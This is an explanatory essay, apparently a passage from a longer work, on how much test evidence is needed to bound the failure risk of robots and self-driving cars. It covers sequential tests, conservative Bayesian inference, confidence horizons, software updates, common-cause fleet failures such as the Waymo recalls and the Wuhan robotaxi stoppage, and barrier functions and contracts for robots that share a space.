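Engineers discover some hazards only when robots operate in the real world, but they need evidence of safety before they deploy them. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call this a "cyclic dependency". He et al. propose to break it by working in a loop. Engineers prove a bound on the residual risk, operate the robot only where that bound is acceptable, and record its failures and near misses. They use the records to improve the robot and prove a smaller bound for the new version. This allows wider use, which produces more data.

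### A ladder with three limits

Suppose a team wants to prove limits of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ in turn, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is false. If it divides δ = 0.05 equally among the three stages, proving each limit θ takes ln(3/0.05)/θ, or about 4.1/θ, tests without a failure.

| Limit (θ) | Tests without a failure | Time for one robot, at ten minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 41,000 | 9 months |
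| 10⁻⁵ | 410,000 | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 million | 78 years |

An unequal division requires fewer tests because the last stage accounts for most of them. If the first two stages get 0.5% each and the last gets 4%, the total falls from 4.5 million tests to 3.8 million.

The team has to divide δ only because it changes the robot between stages. If the robot stays the same and never fails a test, the tests from all stages count together, and totals of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million tests support the three limits with 95% confidence overall. The team could accept a false limit only if the robot passed the first stage whose limit it exceeds, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

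A proven limit of 10⁻⁴ allows very little real operation. A robot with a failure rate just under that limit would fail about 41 times in the 410,000 scenarios needed for the next stage. An operator who accepts a 10% chance of a failure could run only about 1,050 scenarios. Most of the tests for the next stage must therefore be run in simulation, or somewhere a failure harms nobody.

Retrying after a failure also lowers the confidence in an eventual pass. Suppose the robot's risk is exactly at the limit, and the team's repairs after each failure change nothing. With a 5% chance of passing each time, the robot will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5%. The tenth attempt then needs about 9.9/θ tests without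 a failure, a little over three times the usual number.

Restarting the test count after a repair discards evidence against the robot. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss a more cautious rule by Bev Littlewood and David Wright. It keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair made no difference. In their example, a program needs a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 clean tests are enough. After one failure, the total rises to 9,229.

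### Stopping when the results look good

Testers may watch the results as they come in, but an ordinary bound is no longer valid if they use those results to decide when to stop. Suppose again that a robot's risk is exactly θ. A tester plans 3/θ tests without a failure. If the robot fails once, the tester switches to the plan that permits one failure in 4.7/θ tests, and if it fails again, to the plan that permits two failures in 6.3/θ tests. The robot would pass each plan alone with a probability of 5%, but it passes with a probability of 9.4% when the tester switches between them. If the tester can keep switching forever, the robot is certain to pass eventually.

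Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for this. One version compares how well two failure rates, θ/10 and θ, explain the results. After n tests with k failures, the tester calculates

L = (1/10)^k × [(1 − θ/10)/(1 − θ)]^(n − k).

Each clean test raises L very slightly, and each failure divides it by ten. If the true risk is θ, the average value of L stays at its starting value of 1. If the risk is higher, the average falls. Since L is never negative, Ville's inequality implies that in either case it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check L after every test, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and declare the risk to be below θ with 95% confidence.

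For θ = 10⁻⁶, this takes 3.3 million tests if there are no failures, about 11% more than the fixed rule. Each failure adds about 2.6 million tests but doesn't end the attempt. A robot with a tenth of the permitted risk is certain to pass eventually, but one with half the permitted risk may never pass. For such a robot, the tester should compare θ with θ/2 instead, which raises the minimum to 6 million tests.

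### Using what engineers already know

These tests don't use other evidence that engineers usually have about the robot, such as proofs about its safety filter or experience with similar machines. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineers believed about the failure rate before the tests, and updates it with the results. This gives a probability that this particular robot meets the limit, which the confidence levels used so far do not provide.

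Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution. When the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so a robot may pass or fail because of a curve that someone chose for mathematical convenience. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers supply only the few statements they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is below this value". The calculation then uses the worst prior consistent with those statements.

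Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the 275 million fatality-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for self-driving cars. The limit θ is the human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The engineers aim for a rate ε that is a hundred times lower, and have prior confidence c that they have achieved it. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest possible confidence that the car meets the limit is

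c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)ⁿ].

The worst prior puts all the favourable probability at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above θ, because driving would more easily expose a much more dangerous car. With c = 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The formula gives the following results for other values of c.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
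|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The saving is less impressive than it looks, because the 69 million miles only raise the engineers' confidence that the car is as safe as people from 90% to 95%. Engineers who are 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer are already at least 90% sure that it is as safe. If they could justify another five percentage points beforehand, they would not have to drive the car at all. The method also cannot support any limit stricter than ε, however far the car drives, because the engineers made no claim about lower rates.

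A single death changes the result greatly. After one fatality, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion if every rate is equally likely beforehand. Under the worst prior, a good car is now so safe that it would almost never have had the fatality, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

### The confidence horizon

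For a decision about the next few months, nobody needs to know a car's exact failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much longer a system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. They call this amount of operation the confidence horizon. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

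- There is a probability c, judged before operation starts, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.
- If it does have such a fault, its failure rate could be anything.
- Every trip has the same chance of a mishap, independently of other trips, and this chance stays the same in the future.
- The system has had no mishap so far.

Suppose engineers want to operate the system for m times as long as it has already operated. Let u be the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past period without a mishap. It would then get through both the past and the future period with probability u^(1 + m). The lowest possible confidence that the future period will be free of mishaps is

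the minimum, over all u from 0 to 1, of [c + (1 − c)u^(1 + m)] / [c + (1 − c)u].

With c = 92% and m = 5, the minimum occurs at u = 0.69. Out of 1,000 such systems, 920 have no fault and 80 are faulty. About 55 of the faulty ones survive the past period, and only 9 of those also survive the future period. So 975 systems reach the present without a mishap, and 929 of them, or 95%, have none in the future period either. This is the minimum because at a higher failure rate more of the faulty systems would already have failed, and at a lower rate more of them would survive the future period.

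For a future period as long as the past one (m = 1), the formula simplifies to 2√c/(1 + √c). With c = 82%, the required prior confidence is 95%. The table gives the required prior confidence for other cases.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
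| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

Past operation helps most when the period ahead is short. An engineer who gives the system an even chance of being faultless can still be 95% confident that it will keep running without failure for another fifth of the time it has already run. For much longer periods, nearly all the confidence has to come from that prior belief.

The total accepted risk stays bounded, however many periods follow. A faultless system never has a mishap, so with c = 92%, the chance of a mishap over the system's whole life is at most 8%.

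### How a growing fleet shortens the horizon

The horizon is measured in amount of operation, such as vehicle-months, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. With a constant fleet and m = 5, two months without a mishap cover the remaining ten months of a one-year trial, and five years without a mishap cover the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet grows in proportion to the time t since production began, and total operation grows in proportion to t². The horizon h in calendar time then satisfies

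(t + h)² = (1 + m)t², so h = (√(1 + m) − 1)t.

For m = 5, h is 1.45t, so one year without a mishap covers almost another year and a half. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it is constant, but a sudden increase shortens the horizon. If the factory doubles production after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8. If it quadruples production, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and doesn't recover until year eight.

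Bishop and colleagues also consider a new fleet for a controlled site, such as a mine. In their example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. The factory then adds ten vehicles a month, which reduces the horizon to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. An operator can use this calculation to decide how fast to expand.

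A system that drives on public roads and depends on machine learning is very unlikely to be faultless. Bishop and colleagues therefore replace "no fault" with a very low failure rate, which has almost the same effect over a short period. In their example, engineers are 80% sure that a test car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and they want 90% confidence for each step, which gives m = 3. After one car has driven for a month without an accident, three cars can drive for the next month, and then nine. If the company then stops expanding, its 13 car-months of experience cover another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation works for about the first 100 car-months.

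A single mishap eliminates the horizon, because it shows that the system is not faultless and the method assumes nothing about how faulty it is. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation, when a serious accident would be a strong warning. It becomes a problem later, because even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents if it drives far enough. At one accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of at least one accident reaches 50% after about 70 million kilometres. Salako and Muhammad show that engineers can keep some confidence after a failure, but only if they can also justify beliefs about how bad a faulty system is likely to be.

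The assumption of identical, independent trips is also doubtful. A few test cars driven in summer do not sample winter roads, and pooling a whole fleet's trips does not account for flaws that make many cars fail together.

### What an update does to the evidence

Self-driving cars get new software far too often for most to build up a long record with one version. Koopman and Wagner think that developers probably could not afford to repeat a full programme of road tests before each update. He and colleagues require a new proof after every update, because one update can greatly change the robot's behaviour. They hope that importance sampling will make these repeated proofs fast enough, but they know of no effective solution in practical use. Changes in the surroundings worry them less, because they expect most to be slow, so engineers would only occasionally have to retrain the simulator on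 new data.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that this rule discards useful evidence, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. They would let engineers use the old version's record as evidence for the new version if the engineers can argue that the new one is at least as safe. For example, the engineers may have removed known faults or added an independent monitor that can stop the machine. With the monitor, the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. A similar argument applies when the same software moves to an easier environment, where the situations that most often cause failures are less common.

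None of these arguments is certain, because a repair can introduce a new fault and engineers can misjudge which situations are hard. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version must drive because of this doubt. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

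The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from the start, because the engineers had 90% prior confidence in the old version itself, but their confidence in the new one depends on a comparison that they trust only 80%. A longer record for the old version does not always help. Once the record is long enough to leave little doubt about the old version, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the update made things worse. Beyond that point, the new version needs more miles as the old record grows.

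Doubts also accumulate over a series of updates. If a company updates its software every month and is 99% sure each time that the new version is no worse, after a year there could be a 12% chance that the current version is worse than the original.

### Learning from rare failures

In the loop He and colleagues describe, the recorded failures should make the next version safer. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections over batches of examples. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and each batch has 1,000 examples, only about one batch in a thousand includes one. The corrections for dangerous situations are therefore rare, large and erratic, and the network learns slowly from them.

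He and colleagues suggest several ways to make better use of rare failures, an approach they call dense learning. Engineers can build a training set mainly from dangerous situations, but the model may then learn to expect danger everywhere. To avoid this bias, they can train a generative model on the original data and use it to produce additional examples of dangerous situations. They can also change the training algorithm so that it learns only from the critical moments, as Feng and colleagues did with simulated traffic. Or they can give dangerous and ordinary situations separate parts of the network, so that learning about one doesn't interfere with the other.

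The separate parts might also reduce forgetting. When a network trains on new examples, it changes the weights that hold its earlier skills, so a robot that learns to recognise a fallen cyclist may become worse at recognising a standing one. He and colleagues want robots to keep learning from new failures without losing earlier safety knowledge. They cite methods for this but don't report how well these work at failure rates near one in a million.

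Even if every repair works, fixing the failures that engineers have seen may leave most of the risk. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of every million scenarios. One common fault causes ten of these failures. The other ten come from 10,000 rare faults, each of which occurs once in a billion scenarios. In a million scenarios, engineers will see about ten failures from the common fault and about ten more, each from a different rare fault. Fixing the common fault halves the risk, but fixing the ten rare faults lowers it by only one in 100 million, because 9,990 others remain. Koopman and Wagner warn that if hazards are distributed like this, finding enough of them before release may cost too much.

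The repairs could even raise the risk. If each one has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, ten repairs add an average of one failure per million scenarios, a hundred times the reduction from fixing the ten rare faults. Bishop and colleagues note that repeated repairs to a machine learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without a clear improvement. The repaired robot therefore needs new tests. If engineers used the recorded failures for training, the robot's success on those cases is little evidence of how it will perform in others.

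Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, and they let engineers find faults before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Wagner want companies to investigate every near miss, as the aviation industry already does, instead of waiting for a trend in the crash figures.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

The loop also depends on what the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies records that show how often a system failed but not how it failed. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger.

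The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but after one failure it can make the conclusions far too optimistic. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To restore 95% confidence in the same limit, an engineer who knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more decisions without a failure. An engineer who knows only that a mistake occurred would calculate that about a thousandth as many are needed. If engineers cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of mistake, then once they know which kind occurred, no amount of further operation restores confidence.

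Both engineers use the worst prior, but the one with the detailed record has to consider more possibilities. One is that a good monitor's few mistakes would nearly all be false alarms. In that case, a missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The other engineer, whose record shows only "failure", cannot draw this conclusion.

These huge numbers result from a strict target of about one mistake in ten billion decisions, so they show the direction of the error better than its usual size. For existing records that don't include the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad also propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence. Two failures, for instance, could have been two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each.

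The same paper shows that even a perfect record can be misleading if failures are not independent. If the engineers have any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without a failure could also mean that the car has only driven in easy conditions.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argued in a talk called *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that building confidence through accident-free driving exposes other road users to undue risk. He objects to adding up accident-free miles, releasing vehicles or updates in phases, and "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety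 testing" without a driver is unsafe and that expanding in steps does not solve the problem.

A short clean record is weak evidence of safety. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver has a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without killing anyone. If the company then expands the fleet because of that record, the public discovers the danger when the cars kill people.

Koopman proposes to build confidence through a safety case instead. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Testing provides only part of the evidence. Koopman and Wagner also ask for careful engineering, monitoring of near misses after release, and a company culture that puts safety first. A company should release a car only if all this evidence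 supports a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough, and must then use road experience to reduce the remaining uncertainty. While a human supervises the tests, the safety case must also cover the supervisor. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require evidence that the supervisor is alert and able to respond when the car makes a mistake.

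Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method limits the risk in advance. It calculates how much operation a clean record justifies at an accepted chance of a mishap, rather than treating the record as proof of safety. A company that follows the method has to slow its expansion when the horizon becomes too short. A safety case without such a calculation doesn't show how large the next step should be, such as ten cars or a thousand.

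The reply does not cover the first step. Before any operation there is no past record, so the horizon is zero and the public is exposed to all of the initial doubt, which is 20% in the example with one test car. The later steps also depend on the prior, which engineers can get badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues themselves recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to destroy it. Both systems were expensive and had been checked extensively by their developers.

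The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than the dispute suggests. The confidence horizon needs a prior that others can examine, which a good safety case could supply. A safety case, in turn, needs a rule for how fast to expand. Supporters of the two approaches still disagree about whether the public should bear a calculated risk while the evidence is incomplete. Mathematics can quantify that risk, but regulators and the public have to decide whether to accept it.

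## From one robot to many

A bound on residual risk describes one robot, but operators usually want to run many. When copies of a robot work far apart, like lawnmowers in different gardens, operators need to know how many failures the whole fleet has and whether they happen at the same time. Robots that share a warehouse or a street can also endanger one another, so a proof about each robot alone is not enough.

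### Expected failures in a fleet

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the hours of operation. If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, the fleet works 20 million hours a year. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the operator should expect 20 failures a year.

As the fleet grows, the operator needs a stricter limit on failure risk to keep the yearly number of failures constant. The table shows the limit for an average of one failure a year.

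| Robots | Hours of work a year | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million |
| 1 million | 2 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 billion |

In every row, the last column equals three years of work by the whole fleet. A larger fleet collects evidence faster, but its stricter limit raises the amount of evidence needed by the same factor.

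Whether the limit should become stricter as a fleet grows depends on what the robots replace. At their crash rate so far, Waymo's cars would have about two crashes causing serious injury or death over the 200 million miles they now drive each year, and about 22 over ten times that distance. Human drivers would have about 430 over the longer distance, so if each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven mile, expansion prevents injuries even if the crash rate stays constant. Delivery drones that replace nothing dangerous can only add injuries. The public may expect the crash rate to fall as fleets grow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua, "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

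### Failures that arrive together

A common-cause failure is one flaw that makes many robots fail together. Copies of a robot usually run the same software, so they have the same flaws. Shared flaws change when failures happen but not the expected number of failures, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on each other. All three fleets below average 20 failures a year.

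| How the robots fail | Average time between events | Chance of a year without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.6 weeks | 2 in a billion |
| 100 at once | 5 years | 82% |
| All 10,000 at once | 500 years | 99.8% |

An operator whose robots fail 100 at a time will probably see no failures in the first year and may conclude that the fleet is safe. The residual risk is the same for all three fleets because it is an average. A city that has to send ambulances needs a limit on how many robots can fail at once, as well as on the average risk.

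Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan had a failure of this kind on 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars reportedly stopped in traffic, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the police provisionally blamed a system fault and that nobody was hurt. By September, when a limited service had resumed, Baidu had not published the cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which made each car stop where it was. It also describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger trapped on an elevated road for almost two hours.

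Stopping may be a reasonable response when one car loses its connection, but a hundred cars stopping on a city's ring roads block traffic and overwhelm the staff who are supposed to rescue the passengers. A draft Chinese standard would require a car to handle a lost connection without remote help. That would remove one common cause, but the cars would still share their software and their surroundings. FintecDaily notes that Waymo cars also stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Giving the cars different software would not help if every version responds to dark traffic lights by stopping.

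### Faults in Waymo's whole fleet

Waymo's recalls show that a fleet's past record may reveal little about a fault its vehicles share. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. The company knows of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.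 It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Those miles showed that earlier versions had few crashes. They provided almost no evidence about the fault, because the cars had driven nearly all of them before the release was in wide use. Crash figures from later miles would not have revealed the fault either, because it caused no crashes.

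A company can limit the damage from such faults by giving new software to a few robots first. Suppose an update makes a robot fail once every 10,000 hours, and engineers need 44 days from the first failure to begin installing a correction, as Waymo did. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have about 240 failures in that time. If only 100 robots had the update, they would have two or three. However, the smaller group would take about 18 days on average to produce its first failure, compared with a few hours for the whole fleet.

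The other large fault involved freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June.

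Similar incidents continued after the correction. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars in closed lanes after another software update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents had come after corrective actions for those in May. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company told Sataua that the incidents leading to the ban caused no collisions or injuries.

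Before the first of these incidents, Waymo's cars had driven 220 million miles with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. But Waymo based that comparison on human crash rates on surface streets, and it had offered passengers freeway trips in California only since November 2025. The record was therefore strong evidence about safety on city streets but very weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

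Shared software also has an advantage, because one robot's failure can reveal a fault in all of them and allow all of them to be improved. Human drivers do not all improve when one of them makes a mistake. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) begins with an empty Waymo car that encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026).

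### How much a fleet's record is worth

If robots tend to fail together, their records contain less information than the number of hours suggests. Suppose m robots each produce one result on the same day, each result has variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 10.99, so the 1,000 results are as informative as about 91 independent ones.

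| Robots (m) | Design effect at ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent number of independent robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 100.99 | 99 |

The results from one day never provide more information than 1/ρ, or 100, independent results, no matter how many robots the operator adds. Operating on more days, in different weather and places, adds more information than operating more robots on the same day.

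A correlation of 0.01 is very large for rare failures. When one robot fails, any other robot has about a 1% chance of failing on the same day. If the usual chance is one in a million, that is a 10,000-fold increase. In a group of 1,000, about ten other robots would fail on the same day, on average. The design effect is therefore the average number of failures on a day when a given robot fails, including its own.

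Engineers can therefore estimate the effect from Waymo's records. The 13 entries into construction zones in April and May fell on three days, in groups of one, five and seven. Averaged over the 13 entries, the group size is (1² + 5² + 7²)/13 = 5.8, so engineers can learn about as much about the long-run rate from these entries as from two independent ones. Three groups are too few for a precise estimate, but treating the entries as independent would clearly be wrong.

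A record without failures is also weaker evidence when failures are correlated. If every event makes 11 robots fail, engineers need 11 times as many failure-free hours to support the same limit. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, they need 33 million hours instead of 3 million. Engineers cannot tell from a record without failures how many robots would fail together.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what engineers can conclude when they doubt that tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures tend to come in runs if λ is larger. The method is again conservative Bayesian inference, but the engineers also state how likely they think each kind of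 dependence is.

If they have any suspicion that failures come in runs, the worst-case confidence rises at first and later falls, as Salako and Muhammad also found. A simplified example shows why. It uses two of the paper's figures for self-driving cars, a limit of 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose that engineers consider three possibilities before the car has driven at all:

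- There is a 90% chance that the car meets the goal exactly and its failures are independent.
- There is a 9% chance that its failure rate is just above the limit and its failures are independent.
- There is a 1% chance that its failure rate is just above the limit but all its failures would come in one unbroken run. Such a car is almost certain to have a clean record, however far it drives.

| Miles without a fatality | Confidence that the car meets the limit |
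|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 million | 95% |
| 700 million | 98.8% |
| 10 billion | 97% |
| 50 billion | 38% |

At first, miles without a fatality rule out the possibility that the car is unsafe and its failures are independent. But even a car that meets the goal should average about one fatality every 10 billion miles. After 50 billion miles without one, the record is implausibly good, and the engineers should suspect another explanation. Salako and Zhao mention unusually easy tests and undetected failures.

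At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would take 250 years to drive 50 billion miles, so for cars the ceiling on confidence matters more than the fall. Salako and Zhao also calculate the ceiling for a simple system that may have no faults, such as a reactor's shutdown software. If engineers are 70% sure that it has none, and think there is a 10% chance that failures come in runs, no number of clean tests can raise the worst-case confidence above about 87.5%. To reach 95%, they would have to cut that 10% to below 3.7% by other means, such as studying how the software works.

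A few isolated failures can remove the ceiling, because they show that failures do not all come in one run. The engineers then need many more tests, and even more if some of the failures are consecutive. The paper models successive miles, not robots operating side by side, so its formulas do not apply directly to a fleet. But fleets have the same underlying problem, because an unsafe fleet whose robots share a flaw can also go a long time without a failure.

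Doubt about the safety proof is itself a common cause, because every copy depends on the same proof. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider engineers who are 99% sure that the risk per flight of a new aircraft is at most 10⁻⁹ and certain that it is at most 10⁻³. The highest average risk consistent with these beliefs is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

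The 1% doubt accounts for nearly all of the risk in early operation, so proving an even lower limit with the same confidence would hardly reduce it. If the same figures applied to each operating hour of each robot in the fleet of 10,000, the operator would face a 99% chance of at most 0.02 expected failures a year and a 1% chance of up to 20,000. In the worst case, about 55 robots would fail on the first day. Bishop and colleagues approve of the usual precaution of starting with small numbers. A larger fleet also uses up its confidence horizon faster.

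### Robots that share a space

Suppose 100 robots work in one warehouse, and the operator wants the chance of any collision between them to stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The robots form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, so under the union bound each pair may have a collision risk of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. With 1,000 robots there are 499,500 pairs, and the limit for each falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

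Showing a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by testing two robots at a time would take about 15 billion hours without a collision. Testing all 100 together would take only 3 million hours, because it tests every pair at once. But that result applies only to groups of 100 in the same space, so the operator would have to start again after adding ten robots.

A deterministic proof avoids this problem because the risk for each of the 4,950 pairs is zero, so the total is also zero. But the proofs for the individual robots have to be compatible. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second, and each can brake at 2 m/s². Each needs 1 metre to stop, so together they need 2 metres. A safety filter that treats the other robot as a wall classifies a gap of 1 metre as safe, which is correct for a wall but not for a robot moving towards it. If both robots start to brake fully when they are 1 metre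 apart, they collide while each is still moving at 1.4 metres per second.

### Barrier functions for neighbours

A joint barrier function fixes this. If d is the gap, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds, and a is the braking rate, engineers can choose

h = d − v₁²/(2a) − v₂²/(2a),

which is the gap that would be left after both robots stopped. The usual condition, dh/dt ≥ −κh, then involves the commands of both robots. Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt showed in 2017 how to divide such conditions so that each robot can choose its own command. In this example, robot 1 has to satisfy

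−v₁ − v₁u₁/a ≥ −κh/2,

where u₁ is its commanded acceleration, and robot 2 has to satisfy the same condition with its own speed and command. Adding the two halves gives the full condition. Each robot needs to know the gap and the other's speed, but not what the other is about to do. Full braking always satisfies a robot's half as long as h is not negative.

Robots that are far apart can ignore each other. Suppose each robot drives at no more than 2 metres per second and needs up to 1.6 metres to stop, including the distance covered during its 0.3-second reaction time. Then only robots within 3.2 metres of each other need to account for one another. If each of the 100 robots has six such neighbours at any moment, the filters handle 300 pairs instead of 4,950.

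The guarantee depends on each robot detecting every neighbour in time and having a command that satisfies all the conditions at once. Stopping usually works for wheeled robots, but a drone hemmed in on several sides may have no safe command. The robots can also block each other permanently while remaining safe. Two that meet in a narrow corridor will both stop and stay there unless another rule decides which one backs out.

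### Contracts between robots

In a contract, each robot's guarantee depends on how the others behave. For example, a robot guarantees that it can always stop within its share of the gap, provided that the others do the same. This looks circular, because robot A is safe if robot B keeps to the contract, and B keeps to it if A does.

Engineers can remove the circularity by proving the guarantee one step at a time. They show first that the robots start in a safe state, and then that if every robot has kept to the contract so far, each can keep to it at the next step. All of them therefore keep to it at every step, unless a sensor, brake or computer fails.

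Contracts also simplify the probability calculation. If no collision can occur while every robot keeps to the contract, the operator only has to limit the chance that some robot breaks it. The union bound then has one term for each robot instead of one for each pair. The table compares the limits for 100 robots and a total of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Method | Terms in the sum | Limit for each term, per hour |
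|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Neighbours only, six for each robot | 300 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Contracts | 100 | 10⁻⁸ |

The union bound does not require failures to be independent, so the result holds even if a software fault makes many robots break the contract together. Independence does matter if engineers want to count a second layer of protection as reducing the risk, such as a robot swerving when its neighbour fails to brake. If both robots run the same faulty software, the swerve may fail too.

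The contract has to cover robots that stop without warning, as the cars in Wuhan did. Robots from different manufacturers also need compatible contracts. If one company assumes that other robots can brake at 2 m/s², but another company's robots only manage 1 m/s², the robots can collide even if each company has a valid proof. A software update can create the same problem within one fleet while some robots still run the old version.

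### Learned certificates for larger groups

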